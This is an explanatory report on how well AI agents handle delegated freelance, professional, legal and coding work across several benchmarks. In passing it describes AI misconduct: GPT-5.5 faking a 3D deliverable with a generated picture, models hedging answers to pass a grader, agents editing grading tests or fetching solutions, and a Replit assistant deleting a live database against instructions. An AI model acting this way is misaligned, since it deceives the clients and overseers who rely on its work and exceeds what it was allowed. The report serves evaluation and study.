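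When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reported a rate of 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. These results predate Fable 5.2 and the other models released in autumn 2026.

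Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions also improved. In the first evaluations, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor where needed. A separate critic agent also inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents tended to overrate their own work. More time and software alone had not been enough for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the first upgrades. The three models tested in July had similar conditions, so the gap between their scores is better evidence of a difference in ability, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

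Three projects from the July results show why evaluators still reject most of the work:

- A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, along with realistic images in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but a closer look revealed crude, rounded prongs around the stone.
- A tree-care company wanted a 60-second animated advertisement to match a recorded voiceover. Newer models produced smoother animation and synchronised it better with the audio, but still fell short of professional quality.
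- An architecture client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed.

The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would accept none of Fable 5's deliverables for these projects. Its report does not break down the successes by project type, but it names digital art and coding as work that can take a person hours and current models minutes. Current models still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, though a skilled person can do both quickly.

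The bathroom project also shows why judging is hard to automate, since the false picture is convincing unless somebody opens the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, more than twice the human evaluators' results. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to track progress, but a client who relied on it would accept a lot of bad work.

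### APEX-Agents: answers scattered across a project's files

Mercor built APEX-Agents to test AI agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). Teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, taking roles such as partner and associate, exchanging emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets and slides. The projects produced 33 simulated workplaces, called worlds in the paper, with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by using those files.

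The tasks are fairly short. Experts who hadn't seen them before took an average of 1.4 hours per task on a sample of 96. Most tasks require a written answer, and only 12 percent require the agent to create or edit a file. In one example, the agent has to find a company's share price in a valuation model and its earnings in a particular set of accounts, then calculate the price-to-earnings ratio. Brand and Burnham describe a legal task in which the agent has to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The files for that task also include material about another client and other countries' privacy laws.

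An AI grader checks each answer against an average of four requirements. These are mostly concrete facts, so they are easier to check than the quality of a 3D model. The grader agreed with experts on 98.5 percent of 747 test decisions. The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of first attempts that meet every requirement.

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0 percent and GPT-5.2 followed with 23.0 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash completed 36.7 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4 percent all eight times. It met 39.5 percent of the individual requirements, so some of its failed answers were still partly useful.

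Scores have since risen quickly. Brand and Burnham put the best result in February at 30 percent, and Mercor later reported 49.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mercor's current leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 percent, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1 percent.

The rise from 24 to 84 percent exaggerates the models' progress, because Mercor changed the test in between. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some models had learned to hedge. When asked for one valuation, a model might give two, one based on the mean and one on the median. The old grader only checked whether the right figure appeared, so a hedged answer could pass, although a banker would normally have to choose one. In September, Mercor cut the benchmark to 240 tasks, made sure each had one correct answer, and stopped giving credit for hedging.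 The stricter grading lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 percentage points, but the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

Progress on the revised version is easier to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 68.6 percent, and it still had that score in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* after Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4 percent. The test therefore appears to be the same, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon almost 16 points ahead of Fable 5.1. However, Mercor publishes the tasks, so developers can train on them. Mercor also sells training data to companies that build models, so it has a commercial interest in the benchmark being seen as important.

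Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an independent run of 452 tasks with three attempts at each, partly supports Mercor's results. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1 percent, far below the best score on Mercor's leaderboard. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes second with 47.1 percent, close to the 49.6 percent Mercor reported for it on the original test. This agreement suggests that Mercor's earlier results were sound. The top score is probably lower because the tasks are older and less clearly specified, and because the run leaves out the Gemini 4 models, which would be expected to beat Gemini 3.5 Flash.

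Agents are still inconsistent. On the revised test, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all four attempts on 56.3 percent of tasks. Bennett and colleagues trace much of the variation to whether an agent looks for missing information. Mercor had placed details such as a firm's preferred method of calculation in emails and other files, and told the agents that useful context might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93.1 percent of its runs, while Kimi K3 did so on only about 15 percent. Kimi K3 gained more from searching than any other model did, so it could evidently use the information it found.

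The order of the three jobs depends on the scoring. In January, the best all-pass rates were 27.3 percent in banking, 25.9 percent in law and 22.7 percent in consulting. On a later leaderboard for the same 480 tasks, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, banking came last with a best score of 55.7 percent, while law and consulting were just above 67 percent. The later figures appear to be criterion pass rates, which give credit for each requirement met. Banking tasks have about three requirements each, compared with more than four and a half in law and consulting, so an agent is more likely to meet all of them in banking.

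### One model, three very different scores

GPT-5.2 provides a useful comparison because all three benchmarks tested it within a few months.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents, original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the work | Tasks that experts wrote from their own jobs | Past freelance projects, mostly from Upwork | Tasks that experts wrote within simulated projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | Under 2 hours |
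| What the agent receives | A full brief and only the files it needs | A full brief and only the files it needs | A request and about 166 files, many of them irrelevant |
| Usual deliverable | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Visual and audio files | A short written answer |
| Test of success | Experts prefer it to a professional's work or call it a tie | A client would accept it and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | It meets every requirement |
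| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% | 23.0% |

The number of hours a person needs is a poor guide to what to delegate when the projects are of very different kinds. GPT-5.2 did worst on the longest projects, but it also scored far lower on APEX-Agents, which has the shortest tasks, than on GDPval. Within GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks grew longer, while on the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly with the time a freelancer had needed. A person may spend 30 hours on a music arrangement because it involves many small adjustments, and we can infer little from that about whether an agent can do it.

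File types also help explain the Remote Labor Index's low scores. An agent can produce a memo or a spreadsheet by writing text and code, but to check a 3D model or an animation, it has to operate graphical software and judge the visual result. Some of the difficulty comes from the test conditions. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. Files also matter on APEX-Agents, where the three best models in January scored about five to seven percentage points lower on tasks that required a file, a substantial drop given overall scores of 18 to 24 percent.

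Differences in how tasks are specified explain much of the gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents. GDPval tasks include what the agent needs, and experts rated 89 percent of them as well specified. On APEX-Agents, the agent has to work out which of several similar files is current and which conventions the firm follows. Larger and messier file collections are harder still. In early results from Artificial Analysis's own AA-Briefcase benchmark, which involves thousands of files, the leading model met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks.

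Grading also widens the gap. GDPval grades an agent's work relative to a professional's, so a report with a mistake can win if the professional's report has a worse one or is harder to read. APEX-Agents applies an absolute standard, under which one wrong figure fails the whole task. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.2 met only 38.7 percent of the individual requirements on APEX-Agents and would have scored far below its GDPval result even with partial credit. Relative grading can also be strict, as in the Remote Labor Index, which requires work that a client would accept.

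An agent's score can depend on the choice of test, even within a single type of work. According to Mercor's leaderboards, Gemini 4 Argon passes 82.4 percent of the tasks on APEX-Agents, a third of which are legal, but only 27.4 percent on Harvey's test of legal memos and contracts. Before relying on a published score, a firm would need to check whether the test resembles its own assignments in the files involved, the clarity of the brief and the standard the result must meet.

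### From finished assignments to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue in a review for the research group Epoch AI that high scores on self-contained assignments would not show that AI could take over a whole job. During these tests, nobody changes the goal, answers questions or gives feedback, and the agent doesn't need to know the company's strategy or policies. They expect agents that score highly to change work in a similar way to how coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

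Mercor's own research suggests that assignments are only part of a job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent an average of 47 percent of their working time on core activities. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. An agent could therefore complete every task on these tests and still be unable to do a large part of the job.

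One reply to this argument is that it applies less well to freelancers than to employees. A freelance illustrator's job may be little more than self-contained projects plus finding and talking to clients, and Brand and Burnham accept that a clean brief is more realistic in that setting. If an agent can deliver the finished illustration, a client may never hire the illustrator.

A fixed prompt without interaction removes one difficulty of real work, but it can also make agents look worse than they would in practice. A manager who receives a report with the wrong currency can ask for a correction, whereas a benchmark records a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of repeated attempts penalise the model too heavily, because a professional would adjust the instructions after seeing the first result.

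Companies can also change how they organise work. They already write self-contained briefs when they outsource tasks to other firms, and cheap, capable agents would give them a reason to write more of them. AI can reduce employment without doing a whole job. If five analysts spend half their time building models and an agent takes over that work completely, the remaining work would fill only two and a half full-time positions, unless checking the agent's work takes up the time saved or demand for analysis grows.

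The rapid rise in scores on APEX-Agents weakens one part of Brand and Burnham's case, since it shows that agents are getting better at navigating unfamiliar files. It doesn't address the rest, because the test's questions still have fixed answers and don't change while the agent is working.

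## How reliable is delegated legal work?

AI tools now do as well as lawyers or better on bounded legal tasks, such as answering a question about a contract. On whole assignments, the best agents meet about 95 percent of the requirements, but only 20 to 25 percent of their deliverables meet all of them. Invented case citations, the best-known failure, still appear in hundreds of court decisions each quarter, though most of the people responsible for them are not lawyers.

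### Single tasks, compared with lawyers

In February 2025, Vals AI compared four commercial legal AI tools with practising lawyers. Eight law firms supplied questions typical of their work, along with model answers. The lawyers got the same instructions as the tools and two weeks to reply, and did not know they were in a study. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of points from the model answer, so most scores are criterion pass rates.

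| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising a document | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing a court transcript | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting clauses and figures | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Redlining (proposing or reviewing changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
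| Searching US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The AI tools did best when the answer was in a document they had been given. They did worse when they had to make careful changes to a contract or find the right document themselves. Vals AI gives a different redlining score for Harvey, 59.4 percent, elsewhere in its report, but the lawyers scored well above either figure.

Both the AI tools and the lawyers tended to leave things out. One task was to find all the text about disclaimers of warranties in a contract with three such clauses. Every tool found at least one clause, but none found all three. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly said yes but didn't mention that the other party sometimes had a period to fix the problem, which all the tools mentioned. Vals AI attributes many of the lawyers' lost points to short answers.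 Clients often want short answers, so a grading method that rewards every extra detail probably understates how useful the lawyers' work was.

The companies could withdraw a product from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from the whole report, Harvey from the company-filings search task and vLex from the chronology task. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the tools perform as a group. Vals AI discloses that at least one of the companies is its customer.

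Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, extended the comparison to legal research. A group of lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialised AI products answered 200 questions about US law. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. This time, at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. The legal technology site LawNext reports accuracy scores of 79 to 81 percent for the AI products and 71 percent for the lawyers.

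Human grading makes this result more convincing than the first, but the lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, and fewer of their answers scored zero. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not. The comparison also leaves out the three largest legal research platforms. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication.

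These scores are much better than the ones that shaped many lawyers' views of AI research tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. In spring 2024, the products hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of 202 questions. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

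By that definition, a tool can hallucinate while citing a real case. Most of the ten examples the researchers list from Westlaw's product are of this kind. In one, the product attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of its holding in *Robers v. United States*. The rates are now out of date because they describe products built on 2024 models.

Unlike these comparisons, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested people working with the tools. In its randomised trial, 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI (vLex's research product), OpenAI's o1-preview reasoning model or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by a statistically significant 50 to 130 percent. o1-preview deepened the students' analysis, while Vincent AI added no hallucinations.

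Because the tools were assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that they caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because the students produced the work themselves and could correct the tool along the way, whereas a lawyer who delegates sees only the finished memo. The trial also measured the students' work, not how using the tools affected their skills. A separate experiment on legal reasoning at the University of Minnesota comes closer to that subject.

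### From one question to a whole memo

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests agents on whole assignments, such as the Crestview memo on change-of-control provisions. Grupen and colleagues planted nine legal issues in the Crestview files and wrote four to nine criteria for each. These cover the facts, the severity rating, the financial exposure and the recommended action, so an agent must do more than notice that a licence loses its exclusivity when the company changes hands. Other criteria apply to the whole memo, which must total the exposure and set out a timeline for obtaining consents.

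The public version of Harvey's benchmark has 1,250 assignments in 24 areas of law, based on client matters that practising lawyers had handled. The instructions average only 50 words, so the agent has to work out much of the task from the files. Each assignment has about 60 criteria on average, for a total of more than 75,000, and the agent completes an assignment only if it meets all of that assignment's criteria.

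Early scores were very low. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in May that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1 percent of assignments. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 14.2 percent in an independent version of the benchmark, but 13 of the 28 models tested completed no assignments (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026).

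Two independent companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, now run the test on a private set of 120 assignments. Vals AI last updated its results on 19 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations, and its leaderboard includes models released in November.

| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Gemini 4 Argon | Astra for Law 6.2 |
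| Criterion pass rate | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| Assignments completed | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| Credit for work with a material hallucination | Full, if it meets every criterion | None |
| AI graders | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Leader's cost per assignment | $10.55 | $7.33 |

The rise since May is due partly to better models and partly to changes in the test. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no deliverable could meet. Because grading is all-or-nothing, a single impossible criterion fails every agent on that assignment, so those 17 could have made up to 14 percent of the private assignments impossible to pass.

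Because there are only 120 assignments, the leader's score has a standard error of about four percentage points. First and fifth place in the Vals AI version are about that far apart, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Prices differ far more than scores. Meta's Muse Ember completed 25 percent of the assignments at 12 cents each, less than a fiftieth of what Gemini 4 Argon cost.

### Why the missing items cluster

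The two rates differ mostly because the grading lists are long, as in the earlier calculation for the Crestview memo. If each assignment has 60 criteria, each met 96.3 percent of the time, and failures are independent, only about 10 percent of assignments (0.963^60) would meet every criterion.

Gemini 4 Argon's actual rate was 27.1 percent, so its failures must cluster. One likely reason is that some criteria depend on others. An agent that overlooks a termination right will also fail the criteria on how serious it is, what it could cost and what to do about it, so one oversight causes several failures in the same memo.

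Completion rates also vary by area of law. Across the 44 models Vals AI tested, agents completed an average of 30.5 percent of assignments in energy and natural resources, compared with about 12 percent overall. Each area has only about five assignments, so a few easy ones could account for the difference, and the result doesn't establish that agents are good at energy law. Shorter grading lists could also raise the completion rate, because they are easier to satisfy in full.

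By the same figures, an agent that meets 96.3 percent of 60 criteria misses roughly 2.2 per assignment on average. It misses none in 27 percent of assignments, so it misses an average of about three in the rest. The typical incomplete memo therefore meets nearly all the criteria, but a reviewing lawyer can't tell from the score which memos have gaps or where the gaps are.

### Thorough work can still contain inventions

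A grading list checks mainly whether a memo contains what it should, so it may miss content that doesn't belong. For example, a memo could cover all nine issues that Harvey planted and add a tenth that doesn't exist.

Artificial Analysis also checks each deliverable for hallucinations against the source documents, because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influence which work lawyers prefer. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Smaller errors count as minor and don't affect the score.

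| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per assignment | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium effort) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |

An agent can score high for thoroughness and still make claims that the documents don't support. Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest criterion pass rate of the 15 leading entries but also the most material hallucinations. Its hallucination rate works out to about 200 misleading statements over 120 assignments, compared with about four for Astra for Law. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort hallucinates as rarely as Astra for Law but leaves out more. Claude Fable 5.2 does comparatively badly on both thoroughness and hallucinations.

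The check has a large effect on some models' scores. Muse Wonder, another Meta model, completed 23.8 percent of the assignments in the Vals AI version but only 10.0 percent in the Artificial Analysis version. GPT-6.2 Astra's score at maximum effort barely changed, from 16.3 to 15.0 percent. Vals AI warns against comparing the two versions because they use different software and graders, but hallucinations alone could produce a drop as large as Muse Wonder's. That model averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per assignment. If they occurred at random, about 41 percent of its deliverables would contain none, and 41 percent of 23.8 percent is about 10 percent.

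Lawyers also have to check for omissions and inventions in different ways. To find an invention, a lawyer can trace each statement in the memo to its source. That doesn't reveal an omission, because there is no statement to trace. She has to read the contracts and work out what the memo should have included.

### Does one gap make a memo useless?

Harvey defends all-or-nothing grading by saying that lawyers review important work this way. Grupen and colleagues argue that a single missed issue could force the deal team to redo the analysis before closing or cause problems afterward.

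A memo that fails may still be useful, because a partner can repair it. Harvey asks for a "review-ready draft" in the Crestview assignment and expects lawyers to review the work they delegate. If a memo lacks three items out of 60 and the partner can add them in half an hour, the draft may have saved most of a day. The criteria also cover formatting, so a memo can fail for a misplaced heading as well as for a missed termination right.

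The objection holds for flaws that the partner can see. She will probably notice a severity rating that looks too low and can change it in seconds, though a reviewer may miss even visible flaws. But if the memo omits a termination right, she can find it only by reading the contracts, which is the work she delegated. Harvey's standard is therefore close to right for substantive omissions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which counts deliverables that miss at most one or two criteria. This is closer to what a partner needs to know, but it still weights all criteria equally. A better measure would separate out the criteria that could change the advice if missed.

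Neither version has a published human baseline, so Gemini 4 Argon's all-pass rate of 27 percent can't show that agents are worse than the associates who normally write the first draft. An associate who met 98 percent of the criteria, with independent misses, would meet every criterion on only about 30 percent of 60-item assignments.

All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the graders' mistakes. An AI grader that wrongly failed 1 percent of criteria would reject a flawless 60-item memo about 45 percent of the time. Lenient mistakes would let incomplete memos through. Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of three models from different companies and reports that they hardly favour their own companies' products. This addresses favouritism but not errors that all three models share.

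Harvey has a commercial interest in the results because it sells legal software that combines several companies' models. It concluded from its first results that "no single model is a silver bullet" for legal work. It worked with Artificial Analysis on the current version of the benchmark and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the contributors. The outside runs are a check on Harvey's scoring, but they use Harvey's assignments and its view of what a good memo contains.

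Firms that build their own agents might get better results by having them check and revise their drafts. In Harvey's May results, agents that did this had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that drafted without later review did 1.2 points worse. These differences are large given that the best model completed only 7.1 percent of tasks. But checking may not have caused the improvement, because better models may simply check their work more often.

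### Invented citations in court

Some AI errors get past everyone who should have caught them and end up in court filings. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading law firms, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. According to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, apologised to the judge on 18 April. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm's list of errors was three pages long.

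Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy on AI and required its lawyers to train in using it. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that the lawyers had not followed the policy and that a second review also failed. Lawyers from the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell then re-read its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it believed came from AI. Most delegated legal work, such as a client's deal memo, lacks the safeguard of an opponent looking for mistakes.

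The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the main record of court cases involving AI fabrications, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90 percent of the decisions dating from that year. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) shows that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in the cases up to December 2025.

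Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Many of the cases are therefore unrelated to professional work.

The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the fall to better models and tools, but the fall may prove smaller as he finds more decisions. His total grew by about 1,620 between late December and 23 November, while the quarterly figures, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so must be older decisions that he found late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

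Even a complete list would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

Suppose people use AI to prepare 100,000 court documents in one quarter, 1 percent of them contain an invented citation, and 40 percent of those lead to a decision. That makes 400 cases. If AI use then doubles and the error rate halves, the count stays at 400 and doesn't reflect the improvement. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That is plausible given how many documents courts receive, but his list isn't enough to confirm it.

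The list also over-represents errors that are easy to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but they have to read a real case to discover that it was misrepresented.

### Sanctions and the duty to verify

Fines are usually small. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by six non-existent decisions after others questioned them. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations also had to pay $5,000. He told the court that 90 percent of his citations were accurate, but this did not persuade the judges. For citations, courts apply a standard close to Harvey's all-or-nothing one.

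Other penalties can be more serious than a fine. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. But judges don't agree on how strict to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only criticised the lawyer, while a dissenting judge wanted to impose a sanction like those in other recent cases.

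Courts are more consistent about who is responsible. AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content* discusses two federal appeals court rulings from 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, the court held that lawyers' existing duties of competence and candour require them to verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tools they use. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another court indicated that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of hallucinations after so much news coverage and professional training. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state has changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

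A lawyer who delegates a brief therefore remains responsible for every statement in it, and has to do more than confirm that the cases exist. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and did not check the citations. The cases he cited were real, so a search for invented ones would have found nothing wrong. When the other side complained of fabricated quotations, he filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally.

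## How reliable is delegated software development?

In an October 2026 test on hard changes to open-source software, the best coding agent met every essential requirement in roughly half to two-thirds of its attempts. Passing automated tests is a lower standard. Project maintainers who reviewed test-passing changes by 2024 and 2025 models would have rejected about half of them. Software still suits delegation better than most professional work because programmers can find many mistakes quickly and undo them easily.

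### Why software came first

Suppose an online shop wrongly charges 8 percent sales tax on its delivery fee, and a programmer asks an agent to fix this. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and runs the shop's tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the right answer, which might be $118 for a $100 order with $10 delivery. If the agent's version still returns $118.80, the test fails, and the agent reads the error and tries again. Each round can take seconds and needs no human attention. A lawyer has to read a legal memo to check it, because there is no similar automatic test.

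Once the tests pass, the agent submits a pull request, which shows every line it would add or remove. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reviews the request and decides whether to merge it into the main version. A bad change that the maintainer rejects wastes little beyond the time spent on it. If a defect turns up after a merge, the maintainer can restore the old code. Johnston and colleagues call the output of software work "comparatively easy to verify".

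Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't undo everything the program did, such as overcharging a shop's customers. The Replit assistant that deleted a live database against instructions caused this kind of harm because it acted directly on a running system. An agent that could only propose changes on a branch could not have deleted the database, even if it ignored its instructions. The safety of delegating software work therefore depends partly on which systems the agent can access.

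### What tests miss

Passing a test shows that the code gives the right answer in the cases somebody thought to check. The agent could pass the $118 test and leave the same tax error in the code that issues refunds. It could write a second tax calculation when the shop already has one, and someone would then have to update both when the rate changes. It could also write code that lets anyone see another customer's address by changing the order number in a link, and no tax test would detect that.

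Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects are often too strict for grading agents, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that the instructions didn't include.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives the examples of editing the tests that grade the work and fetching a published solution. Its benchmarks include checks for such behaviour and score those attempts zero. A company has to watch for a milder version of this problem. The agent often writes both the code and the tests, and a test that would pass whatever the code did is no evidence that the code works.

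It is even harder to test how well agents handle unclear requirements. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical assignments, asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The instructions list which features to include and which to leave out, and require the result to be at least 5,000 times faster. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts this level of detail with everyday requests, in which a programmer expects the agent to follow the project's conventions and reuse existing code without being told.

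A model that does well on one kind of software task may do poorly on another. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67 percent. But it apparently scored no higher than 28 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's test of whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code.

### What maintainers did with code that passed

The evaluation group METR (2026) measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an agent a problem reported in an open-source project and runs tests on the agent's fix. METR paid four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 changes, which covered 95 problems and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the 31 that had failed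 to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so for only one of the 27 problems those changes addressed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. Nobody told them which changes came from people. They accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes they accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it.

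Some adjustment is reasonable, because the projects had already accepted all of the human changes once. The maintainers also judged those changes to be 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average, which suggests that many of their rejections were matters of taste. But the baseline rests on only 47 changes, so sampling error alone could put its true value anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, and the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

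The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the change did not solve the problem or contained bugs, although it had passed the tests.
- **Breaking other code:** the change solved the problem but damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the change was too long, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons shifted between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not work properly. Claude Opus 4's code had only quality problems on many tasks that earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. A shift from broken to untidy code is an improvement for someone who delegates, because a reviewer can see untidiness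 by reading the change.

METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made its review easier to pass than a real one. But each agent had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. It also says the gap makes its earlier finding, that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, slightly less surprising.

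The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so the results don't show how well agents handle large changes. An earlier METR review covered changes averaging over 500 lines, but it included only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year ago. However, METR estimated that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would widen the gap. That estimate is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

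### A benchmark built around the maintainer's decision

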